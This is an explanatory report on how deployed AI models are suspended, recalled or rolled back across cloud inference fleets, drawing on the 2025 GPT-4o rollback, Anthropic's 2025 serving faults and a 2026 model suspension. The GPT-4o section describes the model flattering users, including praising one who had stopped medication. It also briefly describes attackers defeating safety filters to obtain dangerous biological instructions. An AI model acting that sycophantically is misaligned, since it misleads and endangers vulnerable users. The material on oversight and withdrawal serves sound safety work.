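# Halting or rolling back a deployed AI model across global inference fleets

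## How one model is served from many places, and the ways to take it back

Once trained, a large AI model is a file of learned numbers called weights. To answer questions, a computer loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips and runs each question through them. Each running copy is called a replica. A popular model needs many replicas, in data centres on several continents and often at several companies. All the machines that run the model make up its inference fleet.

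Developers sometimes have to take such a model back, for example when an update behaves worse than the previous version, users find a way around the safeguards, or a government orders the model off the market. Withdrawal is the general term for ending a deployed model's availability through every channel, temporarily or permanently. A channel is a route by which users reach the model, such as the developer's own app, a cloud company's service, or another firm's product that uses the model.

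Most of what outsiders know about withdrawing a deployed model comes from two events. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reversed an update to its GPT-4o model and returned users to an earlier version because the new one flattered them. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disabled its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export-control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Neither company could withdraw a model by switching off a single machine. Tracing the path of one request helps show where a model can be stopped.

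### From a question to a replica

A programmer in Tokyo might use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs to sell access to models from several developers. Her program sends its request through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The request goes to an endpoint, which is a network address together with the name of a model. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the address of Bedrock's main endpoint contains the name of an AWS region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), and a prefix on the model name determines where AWS may send the request. Without a prefix, the request stays in the region where it arrived. The prefix "us" or "eu" lets AWS send it to any region in that geography, and "global" lets AWS send it to any region.

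AWS lists more than thirty regions from which customers can call Fable 5. Only two, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, accept requests that must be processed in the region where they arrive. Tokyo offers only the global option, so a machine on another continent may well answer a request sent there. Anyone who wants to halt the model has to distinguish the region that receives a request from the one that processes it, because blocking requests in Tokyo does not stop the replica in Virginia.

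A router then chooses the replica. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 after faults had degraded Claude's answers, describes this stage in unusual detail. Anthropic ran the Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each model was too large for one chip, so the company divided it over "tens of chips or more". It also kept separate pools of servers, some for ordinary requests and some with settings for very long inputs. Its routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the server that had handled earlier ones.

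One of the faults began on 5 August 2025, when the router started sending some short Sonnet 4 requests to the pool for long ones. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change then made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong pool. Because routing was sticky, users who landed there once were likely to land there again. On Bedrock the same fault peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. It had reached the company's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September, but was still being rolled out to Bedrock when the postmortem appeared.

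Filters called classifiers surround the replica. These smaller programs check inputs and outputs for dangerous content. On Fable 5, AWS charges the customer nothing if a filter blocks the response before the model starts to answer. If the block comes mid-answer, the customer pays for the text up to that point. So the fleet already has a way to cut off a response partway through.

The name look-up, router, customer limits and filter settings belong to the control plane, the systems that decide which model version serves which request. The other part of the fleet is the chips that compute the answers. Most ways to take a model back change the control plane and leave the weights in place.

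### The channels of Fable 5

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists five routes for developers and businesses: Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, a second AWS offering called Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock. The model was also available in Anthropic's own products, including the Claude website and the programming tool Claude Code.

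Users could also reach the model through other services. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's software code, added the model to its coding assistant Copilot, where users could select it in ten places, from the Visual Studio Code editor to the phone app. Companies on Copilot's business plans got it only if an administrator turned it on. Microsoft also offered it in Foundry Agent Service, a product for building AI agents. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5* describes a gateway, a service that resells access to many models through one interface. The gateway can reach Fable 5 through Anthropic, Bedrock or Google. Having three suppliers helps when one of them has an outage, but it also makes the model harder to withdraw, because a halt at one supplier may only push the traffic to the other two.

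The brand on a channel is a poor guide to who runs the machines behind it. AWS alone had two arrangements. Bedrock, in the description of AWS (2026), keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure, whereas Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS and the customer merely logs in and pays through AWS. (For Fable 5 the first half of that needs a qualification: AWS told customers that they had to agree to share prompts and answers with Anthropic, after which the data would leave AWS's boundary.)

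Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Microsoft's Azure cloud and one on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic operates the service in both, but Fable 5 is available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer can therefore find the model in Microsoft's catalogue and pay for it through a Microsoft bill, while Anthropic's machines handle every request. That documentation dates from after the suspension. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* identifies hosting on Anthropic with the earlier "Foundry Preview", and in June Microsoft still listed Fable 5 as a preview, so the arrangement was most likely the same on the day of the order. If so, Anthropic could have stopped serving the model to Foundry customers without anyone else's help, though Microsoft would still have had to correct its catalogue entry.

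According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved customers, through Project Glasswing, a programme focused on defensive security work. The fleet therefore holds one model, even though users see two products with different names and access rules.

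### What an operator can do to a deployed model

News reports use "pulled", "rolled back", "disabled" and "recalled" almost interchangeably, but the actions these words describe differ in what they change and how easy they are to reverse.

| Action | What changes in the fleet | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | New standing instructions precede each conversation; the same replicas run the same weights | Yes, by restoring the old text |
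| Tightening a filter | Classifiers stop more requests or answers; the replicas stay as they are | Yes, by restoring the old settings |
| Limiting users or request rates | The control plane turns away some customers, or accepts fewer requests per minute | Yes |
| Rollback | The control plane sends requests to an earlier version, and replicas of that version take over the work | Yes, while the newer weights exist |
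| Suspension | The control plane refuses all requests; the operator keeps the weights | Yes, by design |
| Permanent retirement | The same refusal, with no plan to resume; the chips go to other models | In principle, while anyone keeps the weights |
| Recall | Service ends, and other holders of the weights return, delete or disable their copies | Only by delivering the copies again |
| Deletion of the weights | Every holder erases the stored file and the replicas in memory | No, if no copy survives |

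The first three leave the model in service. Rollback withdraws one version while the service continues, and the remaining four end the service.

Changing the system prompt, the mildest action, may not reach every user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* refers to a system prompt for the Claude website and apps. Businesses that call the model through the API write their own instructions, so a change to Anthropic's prompt would not affect them. Changes to filters reach more users, but not all at once. When Anthropic revised Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it released the new version first on its own website, apps and developer platform. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as "to follow", without a date.

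A usage limit can be low enough to block access to a model. In June 2026 Microsoft gave pay-as-you-go customers of Foundry a default allowance of 40 requests and 40,000 tokens (fragments of words) per minute for Claude Opus 4.8, and zero of each for Fable 5. These customers could apply for more, but they could not use Fable 5 until Microsoft agreed, even though it was in the catalogue.

In engineers' reports, "rollback" can mean restoring earlier code or settings rather than an earlier model. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had rolled back changes affecting several models, but it had restored earlier settings and earlier code for choosing the next word, without changing the weights. Users may notice no difference between this kind of repair and the return of an older model, but only the return of an older model removes what the newer one had learned. A problem in the weights remains if engineers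 restore only the surrounding code and settings.

Suspension and retirement can look identical from inside a data centre, because in both the control plane refuses every request. They differ in what the developer has committed to. A suspended model may return, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access came back on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls. Retirement normally follows a timetable, which gives customers time to move. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, and the edition of AWS's *Claude Fable 5* for Amazon's European cloud adds a "legacy" period of at least six months. A developer that keeps a retired model's weights could start it again, so until someone erases them, retirement is permanent only if the developer keeps its word.

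Erasure is final only if every copy is deleted. Replicas hold the weights in memory, storage systems keep backups, and partners may have their own files. A developer can suspend a model by changing its own systems, but a recall depends on what other people do with copies they already have, so it needs a separate name.

### The toolkit of 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to organise the ways to take back a deployed model. At the time, most writing on the safety of advanced models dealt with tests before release. The paper starts from the possibility that these tests fail, either because they miss a danger or because the danger arises later, when people find new ways to get more out of a released model. It argues that a developer should then be able to quickly restrict some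 or all users' access to some or all of the model's functions, and it calls each such restriction a "deployment correction".

O'Brien and colleagues sort twenty ways to restrict or withdraw a deployed model into five kinds. A developer can restrict users, either by blocking some or by keeping a list of trusted users who retain access when everyone else loses it. It can limit how much the model is used by capping the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users, or applications built on the model. It can reduce the model's capabilities, for instance by filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can take into account at once, or no longer letting users fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). It can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications. Finally, it can shut the model down by removing it from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, decommissioning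 it by destroying the data and equipment, or barring redeployment until an independent review approves.

The toolkit is part of a four-stage process modelled on a US government guide to computer-security incidents. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a correction, decides who has authority to act, and arranges a fallback model or service to handle requests for the withdrawn one. In monitoring and analysis, it looks for signs of trouble and passes serious ones to the people who decide. In execution, it applies the correction and informs customers and authorities. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and uses the lessons to improve its preparation. The paper suggests making a standing security operations centre responsible for the whole process, because an incident would otherwise involve product teams,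 executives and outside agencies with nobody in charge.

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the weights of a strong model leak. Attackers use the leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a better model, which another company sells through an API, and the better model begins to produce dangerous biological instructions. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Instead, it removes the model entirely, moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators, and strengthens and tests its defences before restoring service.

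The events of June 2026 followed a similar outline: concern about a way past the safeguards, full removal, then restoration. But they involved an order from outside the company, which the scenario does not include. In the paper, the company monitors its own model and chooses among the options itself, and regulators hear about the decision afterwards.

Rollback has no entry of its own among the paper's twenty tools. The paper mentions it under market removal, noting that a developer may have to pull previous versions too if reverting might not cure the problem. The GPT-4o case has since made rollback the best-known remedy. Fallback has also changed since 2023, when it was an emergency arrangement for customers who lost a whole model. With Fable 5, it applies to single requests, so when a classifier blocks one, an older Claude model answers it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows developers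 how to name the substitute in the request so that Anthropic's servers retry without further code. That option does not exist on Foundry, where Anthropic says customers have to build the retry into their own software.

The shutdown category has held up least well because its four variants deal with different things. Market removal concerns who can buy the model, powering off concerns the electricity, decommissioning concerns what happens to the assets, and a moratorium concerns the conditions for return. A company could do any one of these or all four. Powering off is especially ill-suited to a cloud fleet. On 12 June 2026, GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and kept every other Claude model available. That is easy to do by changing what the control plane accepts, but hard to do by cutting the power, at least where several models share a building.

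Two of the paper's warnings have held up better. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable, and it urges developers to be careful about partners who hold weights. It also predicts that companies will become reluctant to withdraw a model once many products depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either. Fable 5 had also been out for three days when Anthropic switched it off. Its suspension is good evidence that a company can stop a model across many channels, but weak evidence about whether a company would choose to do so after customers had built on it for a year.

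### Withdrawal, recall and full shutdown in law

The European Union's AI Act took its terms for these actions, "withdrawal" and "recall", from product safety law, where withdrawal means that shops stop selling a faulty product and recall means that owners return it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the Act's definitions, defines a withdrawal as "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from being made available on the market. A recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and covers any measure aimed at returning it to the provider, taking it out of service, or "disabling the use" of it. A deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Amendments in 2026 added new definitions but left these two unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

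The last part of the definition of recall, which covers disabling use, matters most for a model in the cloud. An engineer would call the events of 12 June a suspension and reserve "recall" for copies held by others. Under the Act's wording, shutting out businesses that already used a system built on Fable 5 looks like a recall, because it disables their use even though nothing is returned. Refusing new customers looks like a withdrawal. Neither definition specifies a duration, so a 19-day stoppage qualifies as readily as a permanent one. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a recall that misses half the copies is still legally a recall. Checking whether it worked is left to other provisions and to inspectors.

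The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which it distinguishes from models. Fable 5 is what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one that other companies can build into many products, while Copilot is a system. The definition of "making available on the market" covers both models and systems, and Article 93, on the Commission's powers, refers to withdrawing or recalling a model. The natural reading applies the definitions of withdrawal and recall to models by analogy. The analogy is loose, because GitHub can remove Fable 5 from Copilot without withdrawing Copilot, and Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5 while Copilot keeps running on other models.

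California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The text archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of any covered model "controlled by a developer", and the operation of all derivatives that the developer controls. Derivatives include unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing, and copies combined with other software. Before training began, a developer would have had to build the capability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly" and write down the conditions under which it would do so. When carrying one out, it would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical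 infrastructure.

This definition is broader than either European term, since it stops training and the developer's private use as well as public service. It is also narrower, because it covers only models the developer controls, and the bill doesn't define "control". Anthropic seems to control Fable 5 on Foundry, because it runs the machines. On Bedrock, lawyers could have argued it either way, because Anthropic has contractual rights over the model but AWS physically possesses the infrastructure it runs on. A stolen copy would have fallen outside the definition, so a developer could have completed a "full" shutdown while that copy kept running.

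### Hard cases

*A capability can be restricted while the model stays in service.* Fable 5 has been restricted this way since its launch. Its classifiers block requests involving offensive hacking and much of biology, and Anthropic advises professional biologists against using the model for research at all. The model is nearly unusable for a virologist's research, but the same replicas will still answer that virologist's question about a lease. This is a restriction of capability, the third of the five kinds in the 2023 paper, not a withdrawal. Restrictions become a suspension when together they block every request. If every channel set its allowance to zero, as Foundry did by default for one class of customer, the model would be suspended even though the control panel showed only a rate limit.

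A customer can also stop using a model without changing its availability to others. Around 10 June 2026, Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the Copilot model menu used by its own staff because Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule conflicted with Microsoft's standards. InfoQ reports that Microsoft continued to sell the model to others.

*A different model can answer under the same name.* When a classifier blocks a Fable request in the Claude apps, an Opus model answers instead, and Anthropic says that users see a notice and a label naming the model that replied. The switch could be harder to notice elsewhere. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded it in a separate log and not in the text of the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Foundry customers can also name their deployments whatever they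 like, and a name such as "my-claude-deployment" doesn't identify the model that replies.

If an operator quietly redirected every request for "claude-fable-5" to Opus in every channel, Fable 5 would be withdrawn even though its name still worked. Telling users matters a great deal, because they may rely on a particular model's behaviour, but it doesn't affect whether the model has been withdrawn.

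The reverse mistake can also happen, and it is more dangerous. If Anthropic had disabled only Fable 5, the more famous name would have disappeared from every menu, but the same underlying model would have kept running as Mythos 5 for approved customers, without the classifiers. The order of 12 June named both. A halt order that lists product names covers only the products on the list, so an order meant to stop a model has to identify the weights and cover every name under which anyone serves them.

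*The model never came out.* A developer may announce a model, find before launch day that it falls short in safety tests, and cancel the release. This is a decision not to deploy rather than a withdrawal, because the public has no access to lose. European law reaches the same result. Its definition of withdrawal covers preventing a system from reaching the market, but only if the system is already "in the supply chain", and a model that has never left its developer is not. If the developer had already placed copies with a cloud partner for launch day, the cancellation could count as a withdrawal, and the developer would have to get back copies that no customer had ever used.

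## Replacing a model with its previous version

When a model update turns out badly, the company usually wants to restore the previous version while keeping the service running. How fast it can do that depends largely on whether any machines still have the old version loaded in memory.

### Two ways back

If some replicas still run the old version, rollback is a routing change. An operator edits a setting in the control plane, and the router starts sending new requests to those replicas without any weights having to move. Running two or more versions side by side like this is called parallel deployment. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes it for guardrails, the filters that screen a language model's traffic for attacks. Several versions of the guardrails run in the same deployment, so customers can move to a new one gradually and return to the old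 one easily. Filters are small, so a spare copy needs little hardware. One replica of a large language model, however, can occupy tens of chips, and a company that kept a complete second set of replicas waiting would need about twice the hardware.

Without that reserve, the operator has to reuse the machines running the bad version. The router stops sending new requests to one group of replicas, and those replicas finish the answers they have begun, which engineers call draining. The machines then load the old weights, pass some checks and return to service, and the operator moves on to the next group. This process is called a rolling replacement, and each group is called a wave.

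The time it takes follows from two numbers. Suppose each wave replaces a share f of the replicas and lasts a time t. The fleet then needs 1/f waves, one after another, and the whole rollback takes

t × (1/f) = t/f.

In a hypothetical rollback where each wave covers 5% of the replicas and lasts one hour, the fleet needs 1/0.05 = 20 waves, which take 20 hours. (OpenAI has not published the procedure it used for GPT-4o.) If the division doesn't give a whole number, the result is rounded up, so a fleet rolled back 30% at a time needs four waves.

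Spare capacity limits how fast the operator can replace the model, because larger waves finish the job sooner but take more machines out of service at once. At 5% per wave, the other 95% of the fleet carries all the traffic. At 10%, the job takes ten hours and the remaining 90% carries the traffic. Replacing everything in a single wave would take an hour, but nobody would get an answer during that time, which amounts to a short suspension.

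The bad version also keeps answering while the waves proceed. In the example, every working replica runs it during the first wave and none does during the last. With steady traffic, it supplies half of all answers over the 20 hours, as many as it would give in ten hours without a rollback. An operator can improve on this by choosing which users are sent to the restored replicas first.

### What takes up the time in a wave

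A replica cannot start serving "until the last byte is resident", according to *FlashBoot* (2026), which describes a system for loading weights quickly. But loading no longer has to be slow. *TENT* (2026), which describes a system for moving data between machines, reports installing new weights for models of about a trillion parameters on hundreds of GPUs within tens of seconds. The updates were for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model's weights change often and the machines that generate its practice answers need each new set quickly.

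If t consisted only of loading time, twenty waves would take well under an hour. A training cluster is an easier setting than a global fleet, where the operator may first have to copy the old file across an ocean. Even so, the operator probably spends most of a long rollback draining, checking and watching for trouble, and can choose to shorten all three.

Draining requires a decision about any answer that is half written when the weights change. *Miles v0.1* (2026), another system for training, can abort the request, leave it in place while the weights change around it, or, by default, pull it back and resume it on the new weights. In a public service, aborting would give the user a broken answer, and leaving the request in place would produce an answer begun by one version and finished by another. Pulling it back and resuming looks best for a rollback, although any text the bad version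 had already written might stay on the screen.

Miles also includes a check that the machines received the right weights. It fills the memory reserved for the weights with random numbers before running the first update, so any part the transfer missed still contains noise when the system compares the two copies. A similar check would be useful in a rollback, because two versions of a model often have the same shape, and a faulty transfer could leave some of the new version's numbers inside the old one without causing an obvious failure.

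### Staged releases and early reversal

An update is easiest to reverse before it has reached everyone. In a staged, or canary, release, the operator first sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares the results with those of the old version, which still serves everyone else. If something goes wrong, the router can send the affected users straight back to the old version, because it is still loaded on most of the fleet. Once the release is complete, the operator can switch back this quickly only if it has kept old replicas running.

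Staged release is standard practice in software engineering, but according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), it has received little formal study for models whose input data changes over time. The data can shift while the new version is being compared with the old one, and the same shift may have spoiled the new version's training. The paper proposes testing how long the comparison should run and how large a difference should trigger a rollback, instead of relying on what it calls "fixed operational folklore".

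*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how Alibaba, the Chinese commerce and cloud company, releases new versions of its inference engine, the software that loads models and runs requests through them. The engine serves about 100 models at Alibaba and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. After a new version passes its tests, the team deploys it to a limited part of production and compares its error rates, abnormal outputs, response times and resource use with those of the serving version. A worse result pauses the release and can trigger a return to the previous version. These releases don't necessarily change the models' weights, but the same steps would work for replacing a model.

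Guo and colleagues also recommend keeping a way for operators to redirect traffic by hand. Automated routing can fail or behave in ways nobody understands at the time, and operators may need to act before they have found the cause. A rollback that depends on automated routing would be unavailable in some of the incidents that call for one.

A staged release protects users only if the operator measures what goes wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had no comparable measure for flattery six weeks earlier.

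### The GPT-4o reversal of April 2025

The fullest account of this case is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, which shapes how an already capable model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

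One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned higher rewards in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

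The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. The release notes for 25 April described "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model praising nearly anything, some of them alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a reported case in which a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking "your truth".

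OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment".

OpenAI did not say whether it reloaded machines in waves or moved traffic to replicas that were already running. Its 24-hour rollback would fit the invented example above fairly well, but would also fit a gradual shift of traffic with long pauses for checking. The figure is good evidence of how long a careful rollback took at a company that reported 500 million weekly users, but we can infer little from it about how fast the company could have gone by accepting more risk of an outage.

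Published accounts differ on how long the episode lasted. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts it at about three and a half days, Georgetown Law counts four days from the update to the rollback, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted "after a week". By OpenAI's dates, about five days passed from when the first users received the update to when the last users lost it.

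#### Why the prompt came first

A new prompt takes effect without reloading the model, which explains the order of events. OpenAI has not published the wording it changed. The developer Simon Willison suspected that it had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe", but he acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that OpenAI never confirmed this.

People close to the matter disagreed about how much the prompt influenced the model's behaviour. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which would make the prompt part of the cause. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and prompting cannot simply switch it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints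 about tone* (2025). Both can be right, since OpenAI had changed the weights and the prompt together, as Lambert notes. But OpenAI started replacing the weights within a day of changing the prompt, so it evidently did not think the new prompt was enough.

#### Free users first, paid users later

OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o to free users before paid users. On Tuesday 29 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had started the rollback "last night" and completed it for free users, and that he hoped to finish with paid users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces his message. By 30 April, The Decoder had reported that the rollback was complete.

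Altman gave no reason for the order of the rollback. The order shows that OpenAI could choose the version by type of account, so it may have divided its waves by user as well as by machine. It also meant that two people who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Tuesday could reach different versions of the model.

#### The API name

It is less clear whether the April update also reached software developers. OpenAI offered them dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refer to fixed versions, and the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which referred to whatever version ChatGPT was using. On 27 March OpenAI stated that its newest version was available as chatgpt-4o-latest, and on 26 April The Decoder wrote that the name still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model.

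If that was accurate, programs that used chatgpt-4o-latest were switched to the flattering version and later switched back, without their owners changing anything. Programs that used the dated name would have been unaffected. But OpenAI's release notes for 25 and 29 April do not mention the API, and its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, refers to a rollback "in ChatGPT". Neither confirms that chatgpt-4o-latest was switched to the flattering version or back.

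#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

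The trial on a small share of users gave the wrong result. Alibaba's comparison would probably have passed the update too, because a flattering model can respond quickly, use a normal amount of memory and produce no errors. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a possible explanation that Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox suggested at the time, which is that a flattering answer wins a single side-by-side comparison and becomes tiresome only when every answer is like that. If she was right, running the trial for longer might have caught the problem, but adding more users would not have.

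Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

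OpenAI's account covers an update inside its own product, where the company decided which version to serve. It mentions no cloud partner that had to change a router, reload a machine or correct a catalogue, so it does not show how long a rollback takes when other companies also serve the model.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem offers some evidence on that point, although it concerns faults in the software around the models, not in the weights. There were three overlapping faults, including a routing error that sent short requests to the wrong servers.

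| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long ones | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon Bedrock on 18 September |
| A wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's API put stray characters into answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
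| New code for choosing the next word set off a hidden fault in a compiler, affecting Haiku 3.5 and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September; also for Sonnet 4, as a precaution |

The Bedrock date, which is later than the postmortem, comes from a summary on FAUN.dev, a site for software developers. Only the routing error affected Bedrock and Google Cloud, so it allows the only comparison between channels. The fix took 12 days from its first deployment to reach all of Anthropic's platforms and Google Cloud, and 14 days to reach Bedrock. Both took far longer than OpenAI's 24 hours, but there was little reason to hurry because the error had affected very few requests on Bedrock and fewer than 0.0004% of those on Google Cloud. The dates show that one repair can finish at different times in different channels, but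 not how long an urgent repair would take.

An announcement that a problem is fixed can be misleading. On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its public status page that it had deployed mitigations for all the problems and saw no ongoing issues. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the company marked the incident resolved on 17 September. According to the dates in the table, the routing fix was still incomplete on Anthropic's own platforms on 12 September and on Bedrock on 17 September.

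Most of the delay came earlier, while Anthropic was working out what to reverse. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, but the complaints did not point to a single cause because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had worsened the routing error. OpenAI had an easier task because it had just released one large update and users all described the same behaviour.

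The compiler fault also shows that a rollback can leave the underlying problem in place. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. Rolling back the new code restored the earlier behaviour but did not fix the compiler. Anthropic then switched to a slower, exact method of picking the most probable words and worked with the compiler team on the fault.

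### When the old model is not the cure

A product can also perform badly when its model is fine. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected. The blog gu-log (2026) quotes the dates from Anthropic's post. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March it began clearing the model's older reasoning from conversations, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction telling the model to be less wordy, which it removed four days later.

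Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). From outside Anthropic, the model could easily seem to have gotten worse. If Anthropic had responded by loading an older model, the changes would have stayed in place and users would have lost the newer model.

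### What makes an old version unusable

Even when the weights are at fault, the previous version may not be available or may not help.

A company cannot roll back to a version it has deleted. Even if it has kept the weights, people outside the company may have no way to request them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users objected, and by 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users, so OpenAI had evidently kept the weights. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

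Developers have less control than the provider over returning to an old version. OpenAI removed the name chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, and according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI never issued a dated name for later versions. OpenAI may still store the version it restored in April 2025, but developers have no name they can use to request it.

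*The surrounding software has changed.* Old weights need an engine that can still load them. Guo and colleagues point out that weights must be laid out in memory the way the chip's low-level programs require, even when the weights' dimensions have not changed, and that a change made for one model can break others that share the same software. Alibaba therefore reruns tests on existing models when it changes a shared part. An old version that is no longer included in those tests may fail when someone needs it.

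The difficulty of going back to a previous version depends on how much the two versions differ. To support the Qwen3.5 model, Alibaba's engineers changed two lines in the part of the inference engine that all models share. For DeepSeek-V4, which stores its working data differently, they changed 5,207 lines. These figures are for adding models, but they suggest that going back one step within a family is usually simple, while going back to a version with a different design may also require the old engine.

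*The prompts and tools no longer match.* Companies adjust a model's instructions and tools to suit the current version. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped canvas, a separate window for writing and code, from its GPT-5.5 models and moved those functions into the chat. An older model brought back after that might receive instructions for tools it has never used. OpenAI wrote the emergency prompt of 27 April 2025 to restrain the new model, and if the prompt stayed in place after the rollback, the old model was following instructions written for the newer one. To restore a version safely, engineers also have to restore the prompt and tool settings they tested with it.

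*The stored data comes from the newer version.* While a replica reads a conversation, it saves intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. These results depend on the model's weights, so the operator has to discard them or label them by version to keep the older version from using the newer one's calculations. In the three Alibaba services that Guo and colleagues measured, replicas found reusable results up to 80–90% of the time. If the results are discarded, the machines have to process far more text from scratch, just when a rolling replacement has reduced their number. This may be one reason careful operators replace replicas slowly.

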